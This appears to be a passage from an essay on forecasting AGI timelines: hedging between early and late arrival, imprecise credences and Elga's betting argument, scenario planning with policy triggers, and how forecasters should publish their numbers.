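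A small calculation shows how much these reasons can matter. Suppose a project aimed at a late arrival is worth 1 point if AI takes more than five years to arrive and nothing if it comes sooner. With Ord's 20% chance of arrival within five years, its expected value is 0.8. Suppose a project aimed at an early arrival is worth 2 points if AI comes within five years, because of its extra leverage. If it is worth nothing otherwise, its expected value is 0.4. If it is worth half a point in the late case, its expected value is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the two projects tie. With that same half point and the commenter's 50% chance, the early project wins by 1.25 to 0.5.

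The calculation depends on numbers that nobody has measured, especially the value of preparing for early AI if AI comes late. The objection the commenter took most seriously was that much of the work should aim at improving the long-term future, and that such work may have more leverage if AI arrives later. Another reader doubted that the field is hedging well, because in their experience reports on problems other than alignment almost never discuss how anyone would solve them if AI came soon.

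*The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* model, argues that a person who hedges between early and late AGI may do badly in either case. Someone who expects AGI in a few years might go straight into state-level policy or ally with the current administration, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a long time building expertise. Ord's argument is easier to apply to a whole community, since some members can prepare for an early arrival while others start a ten-year project.

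### When the evidence supports no exact number

Ord's distribution is wide but exact. It gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years, and it would be hard to name any evidence that favours 20% over 15% or 25%.

In an online exchange, a critic of the *AI 2027* forecasts told one of the people behind them that forecasters shouldn't state distributions much more precise than they can justify. If a modeller can't find a reason to prefer a median of 40 over 50, or the reverse, the critic would keep both numbers and everything in between instead of settling on 45. The critic would still rule some numbers out, and thought AI was moving too fast for a median of 2060 to be reasonable.

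The forecaster agreed that nobody can estimate the model's parameters very precisely, but defended the exercise because it gives people a framework for thinking about timelines and makes the forecast's reasoning easy to inspect. The critic replied that if the evidence supports only an imprecise forecast, publishing an imprecise one is more transparent.

Another sceptic, who had been arguing against forecasts based on METR's time horizons, claimed to be "radically" uncertain about timelines and thought nobody had a good inside view. This person's uncertainty was "in the exponent", which suggests doubt about whether AGI is closer to 3, 10, 30 or 100 years away. Yet they had put their own median between the mid-2030s and 2040. A single distribution can represent that much doubt, and Ord's nearly does, with its tenth percentile at 3 years, its median at 12 and its ninetieth percentile at 100.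 Radical uncertainty in this sense calls for a wide distribution but doesn't by itself require giving up exact probabilities.

A forecaster can replace a single probability with a set of probabilities, which philosophers call an imprecise credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the set as a committee. Each member has an exact probability for everything, the members disagree, and the person believes only what they all agree on. If someone's credence in AGI by 2035 is 20–70%, the members could all still agree that AGI is more likely by 2040 than by 2035, and that AGI by 2035 is less likely than getting at least one head in two coin tosses, which has a 75% chance.

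This range means something different from Ord's 3 to 100 years, which he thinks has an exact 80% chance of containing the right date. It also differs from the spread of opinion in a survey, where each respondent may have an exact number. A reader who sees only "35–65%" for TED-AI before 2028 can't tell whether the forecasters disagree with one another or share a single imprecise view.

### What a single probability leaves out

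The main argument for imprecise credences is that a single number can't show how much evidence lies behind it. Suppose someone has tossed one coin 100 times and seen 50 heads, but has never tossed a second coin, which may be biased either way. The natural probability of heads is 50% for both. A set of probabilities can show the difference in evidence, because it would be close to 50% for the first coin and span 0–100% for the second.

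Defenders of exact credences reply that the difference between the two coins appears when new evidence arrives. By Laplace's rule, one more head would raise the probability of heads from 50% to 50.5% for the familiar coin, and from 50% to 67% for the unknown coin. A forecaster can likewise say "50%" and add how much a particular result would change it.

But that reply doesn't explain why many people would rather bet on the familiar coin. The economist Daniel Ellsberg devised a sharper case. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 others, which are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which makes sense only if they think red is more likely. Yet they would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which makes sense only if they think blue is more likely. No single set of exact probabilities fits both choices. Someone whose credence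 in blue is the whole range from 0 to 2/3 can make both choices by preferring bets with known chances. Defenders of exact credences can still say these people are making a mistake.

The philosopher James M. Joyce argues that when evidence is thin, even someone with unlimited computing power shouldn't have exact credences (degrees of belief), because the evidence doesn't support any. He also accepts that people don't really have exact credences, but that isn't his main point. Carr (2019) argues instead that when evidence is unclear, people should have exact credences and also be uncertain about which credences the evidence supports. Forecasters do something similar when they put a probability on their model being wrong, since they use one probability to express doubt about another.

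### Elga's two bets

The best-known argument against imprecise credences is in Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010). Elga imagines a stranger pulling a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and asks how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. He argues that a perfectly rational person must have an exact answer, even though it is tempting to refuse to give one, because there is no good account of how someone without one should act.

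His argument uses two bets, applied here to AGI by 2035. Bet A loses $10 if AGI arrives by then and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if AGI arrives by then and loses $10 if it doesn't. A bookmaker offers a bettor A and then B. The bettor knows that both will be offered, learns nothing about AGI in between, and cares only about money.

| Credence in AGI by 2035 | Expected gain from Bet A | Expected gain from Bet B | Gain from taking both |
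|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $10.00 | −$5.00 | $5 |
| 45% | $3.75 | $1.25 | $5 |
| 70% | −$2.50 | $7.50 | $5 |

Taking both bets wins $5 whatever happens, so refusing both is a mistake. Someone with an exact credence will always want at least one of them, because Bet A looks good to anyone below 60% and Bet B to anyone above 40%. But if someone's credence is the range 20–70%, some values in the range favor each bet and others oppose it. If either choice is reasonable when the values disagree, this person may refuse A, then refuse B, and give up a certain $5.

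Governments could make the same mistake without placing any bets. Officials might reject an emergency plan for AGI because it could be decades away, then reject a ten-year training programme because AGI could come before it finishes. Each decision is defensible under some reasonable forecast, but together they leave the country unprepared whether AGI comes soon or decades from now.

Elga considers several rules that would forbid refusing both bets. One is to bet according to the middle of the range, here 45%. But then a ticket that pays $100 if AGI arrives by 2035 is worth exactly $45, and people who thought the evidence too thin for an exact probability should be just as suspicious of an exact price. Another is to say that refusing Bet A narrows the person's range to 60–70%, so that they will accept B. People would then change their minds about AGI because they turned down a bet, even though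 turning it down gives them no evidence about AI.

The remaining proposals leave the person's beliefs unchanged and require their choices to be consistent with each other. Someone who refuses A must then take B, although they could have refused B if nobody had offered A. Elga objects that B's possible gains and losses and the person's beliefs are the same in both situations, so it makes no sense for B to be optional in one and compulsory in the other.

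The philosopher Isaac Levi, who defended imprecise credences, accepted that a rational person may refuse both bets. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) argues that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong, and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of choices.

Elga later conceded, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), that his argument fails against one decision rule, which is to choose the option whose worst expected result across the whole committee is best. The rule works if the person thinks ahead. Someone with a credence of 20–70% who refused Bet A would also refuse Bet B, whose worst expected result is a loss of $5, and end up with nothing. If they accepted A, they would then accept B, because that turns a possible expected loss of $2.50 into a certain gain of $5. Seeing this in advance,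 they take both bets. But the rule sometimes tells people to pay to avoid learning relevant information, which would make it awkward for a government deciding whether to fund tests of new AI systems.

The concession weakens Elga's conclusion that no good rule exists, but anyone who adopts imprecise credences still has to choose a rule and accept its odd consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even if every rule failed, this would show only that it is hard to act on thin evidence, and people could still be right to suspend judgement.

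### Choosing the endpoints

Replacing a single probability with a range such as 20–70% means choosing two exact numbers instead of one. If the evidence is too weak to justify 45% over 46%, it can hardly justify a lower limit of 20% over 19%. Similarly, a critic who accepts every median date from 2040 to 2050 but rejects 2060 must set a cutoff somewhere, and will have no better reason for it than a forecaster has for a single median.

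Philosophers have suggested giving the range vague edges, or using a set of sets of probabilities, but each raises the same question again. Assigning weights to the probabilities in the range leads back to a single number. If a forecaster gives 20%, 40% and 70% equal weight, the average is about 43%, and betting on that average is the same as having an exact credence.

The Encyclopedia says people should use a more complicated model of belief only when a simpler one leaves out something that matters. Calculating the tides requires including the Moon but not Venus, and calculating the path of a cannonball requires neither. For beliefs, a range with rough endpoints may be complicated enough.

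A forecaster can't avoid the problem by choosing the widest range. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of AGI by 2035 at 10–80%, then sees evidence that is ten times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. The odds at the lower end rise from 1 to 9 to 10 to 9, and at the upper end from 4 to 1 to 40 to 1, so the range becomes 53–98%. A starting range of 0–100% would stay at 0–100%, because no evidence can move a probability of zero or one. Someone who chose that range because they claim to know nothing about AGI would therefore never learn anything from benchmarks, or from METR's visit to Anthropic. A useful range has to exclude some probabilities, so the forecaster still has to choose its endpoints.

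Ranges are also harder to check. A forecaster who gives an exact probability gets the best expected Brier score by stating what they believe. Philosophers have proved that no scoring rule that returns a single number can reward honesty in this way for imprecise credences, such as ranges. Neither outcome would count much against someone who said 20–70%, and they might be tempted to widen the range further.

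A forecaster can sometimes calculate the ends of a range. Suppose she gives a 60% chance that researchers will find the algorithms for AGI by 2035 and a 70% chance that companies will have enough chips, but doesn't know how the two are related. The chance of both can't be above 60%, the chance of the less likely one. It can't be below 30% either, because the two probabilities add up to 130% and so must overlap by at least 30 points. If she assumed the two were independent, she would get 42%, but the range of 30–60% doesn't depend on that assumption.

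A range is enough for many decisions. If the chance of transformative AI within five years is anywhere from 20% to 45%, the book in the earlier example is worth 55 to 80 points, which is always more than the report's 50. If the range is 20% to 70%, the book is worth 30 to 80 points and could be worth less than the report, so its author would have a reason to improve the forecast before choosing.

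### Scenarios and triggers

Government planners often prepare for events without agreeing on how likely they are. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments prepare for AGI in the same way, as they do for a possible conflict over Taiwan. They suggest that planners identify scenarios that are plausible, important and hard to deal with, including early arrival, and work out responses to each. A forecast helps show which scenarios are plausible, but small changes in its median make little difference to this planning.

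The approach still requires judgements about probability, because planners can't prepare for everything. Sarma and colleagues describe the usual argument that preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early, but warn that it could justify almost any amount of spending. Early regulation may favour big companies and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions it prevents. Sarma and colleagues suggest starting with measures that would be useful whenever AGI arrives, such as government teams that can test AI systems. They acknowledge that if AGI is one to four years away, many of these preparations won't be ready in time.

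The right moment to act also depends on the policy. Security measures should respond to what AI systems can do in the laboratory, before companies release them, while support for research should continue whatever the forecasts are. Help for displaced workers can wait for evidence of job losses, but governments need to build the systems to deliver it before then, because new benefits and training programmes take years to set up.

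Sarma and colleagues also want forecasts that depend on policy. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance doesn't learn whether any decision would change that chance. A forecaster could instead give, for example, one probability assuming the government restricts chip exports and another assuming it doesn't.

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of triggers that should make people revise any plan built on a late arrival of AGI: AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and the automation of more than half of AI research. The two may happen far apart. In Kwa's model, automating half of AI research corresponds to a 2x speed-up. The AI Futures Project's estimate of 1.7x for Anthropic in November corresponds to about 41% automation, and probably more, because a 1.7x acceleration of overall progress requires a larger speed-up of research work. The second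 trigger is therefore close and may already have been reached. The first looks further off. METR's 80% time horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026. Reaching two working weeks, or 80 hours, takes 4.7 doublings, and at Lifland's 4.5 months each that would happen in early 2028, although AI could complete a single impressive project much sooner.

Sarma and colleagues advise against making such triggers automatic. AI has already passed professional exams and exhausted benchmarks that people expected to last for years, and policy didn't change dramatically after any one of these. The right threshold is hard to choose in advance, and people disagree about what crossing it means. Sarma and colleagues would rather use the indicators to structure regular reviews. Officials can always decide each time to wait for more evidence, but they could at least commit in advance to the date of the review and the questions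 it must answer.

### What to publish

To use a forecast, a reader needs to know what it predicts, what it assumes, and how the forecaster got from a model to a final number. The table shows these for the invented forecaster from earlier sections, whose model gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2035.

| Part of the forecast | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition | AGI as the LEAP panel's Wave 8 survey defined it |
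| Date | By the end of 2035 |
| Conditions | No deliberate slowdown |
| Model output | 60% |
| Number after doubts about the model | About 48% |
| Reason for the gap | 75% trust in the model, because nobody has tested its equations for AI research, and a 10% chance of AGI by 2035 if it is wrong |
| Number after other people's views | About 36% |

The gap between the model's output and the adjusted number shows how much the forecaster doubts the model, and the reason for the gap shows what would close it. If someone tests the equations and they hold up, the adjusted 48% should rise towards the model's 60%. If forecasters give their numbers both before and after deferring to others, their peers can use them without starting a deference cascade.

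The forecaster can also show how much the 48% could vary. If any trust in the model from 60% to 90% and any fallback probability from 5% to 25% seem equally defensible, the lowest result is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 5% = 38% and the highest is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 25% = 56.5%. Readers can dispute these endpoints because each comes from stated judgements. Giving this range with the 48% comes close to what the critic of *AI 2027* asked for, and the 48% can still be scored.

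A full forecast also gives the number without the condition, for readers who want to know what will actually happen. It needs several dates too, since doubt about a model may barely move the median while making very late dates much more likely. One of Ord's readers suggested giving the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile, much as American universities report the test scores of the students they admit. Another thought three numbers would confuse most of his friends. Ord suggested telling them that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. An 80% interval alone is less useful. One commenter reported that the AI Futures Project's intervals for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195 for Kokotajlo and from 2028 to 2165 for Lifland. Those intervals hide most of their disagreement about the next few years.

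Halstead's August forecast for the Automated Coder nearly meets this standard, omitting only how much weight he gives the model and how much he gives his fallback. Any forecast should also include the date it was made, since the Kokotajlo distribution that Ord used in early 2026 was out of date by November.
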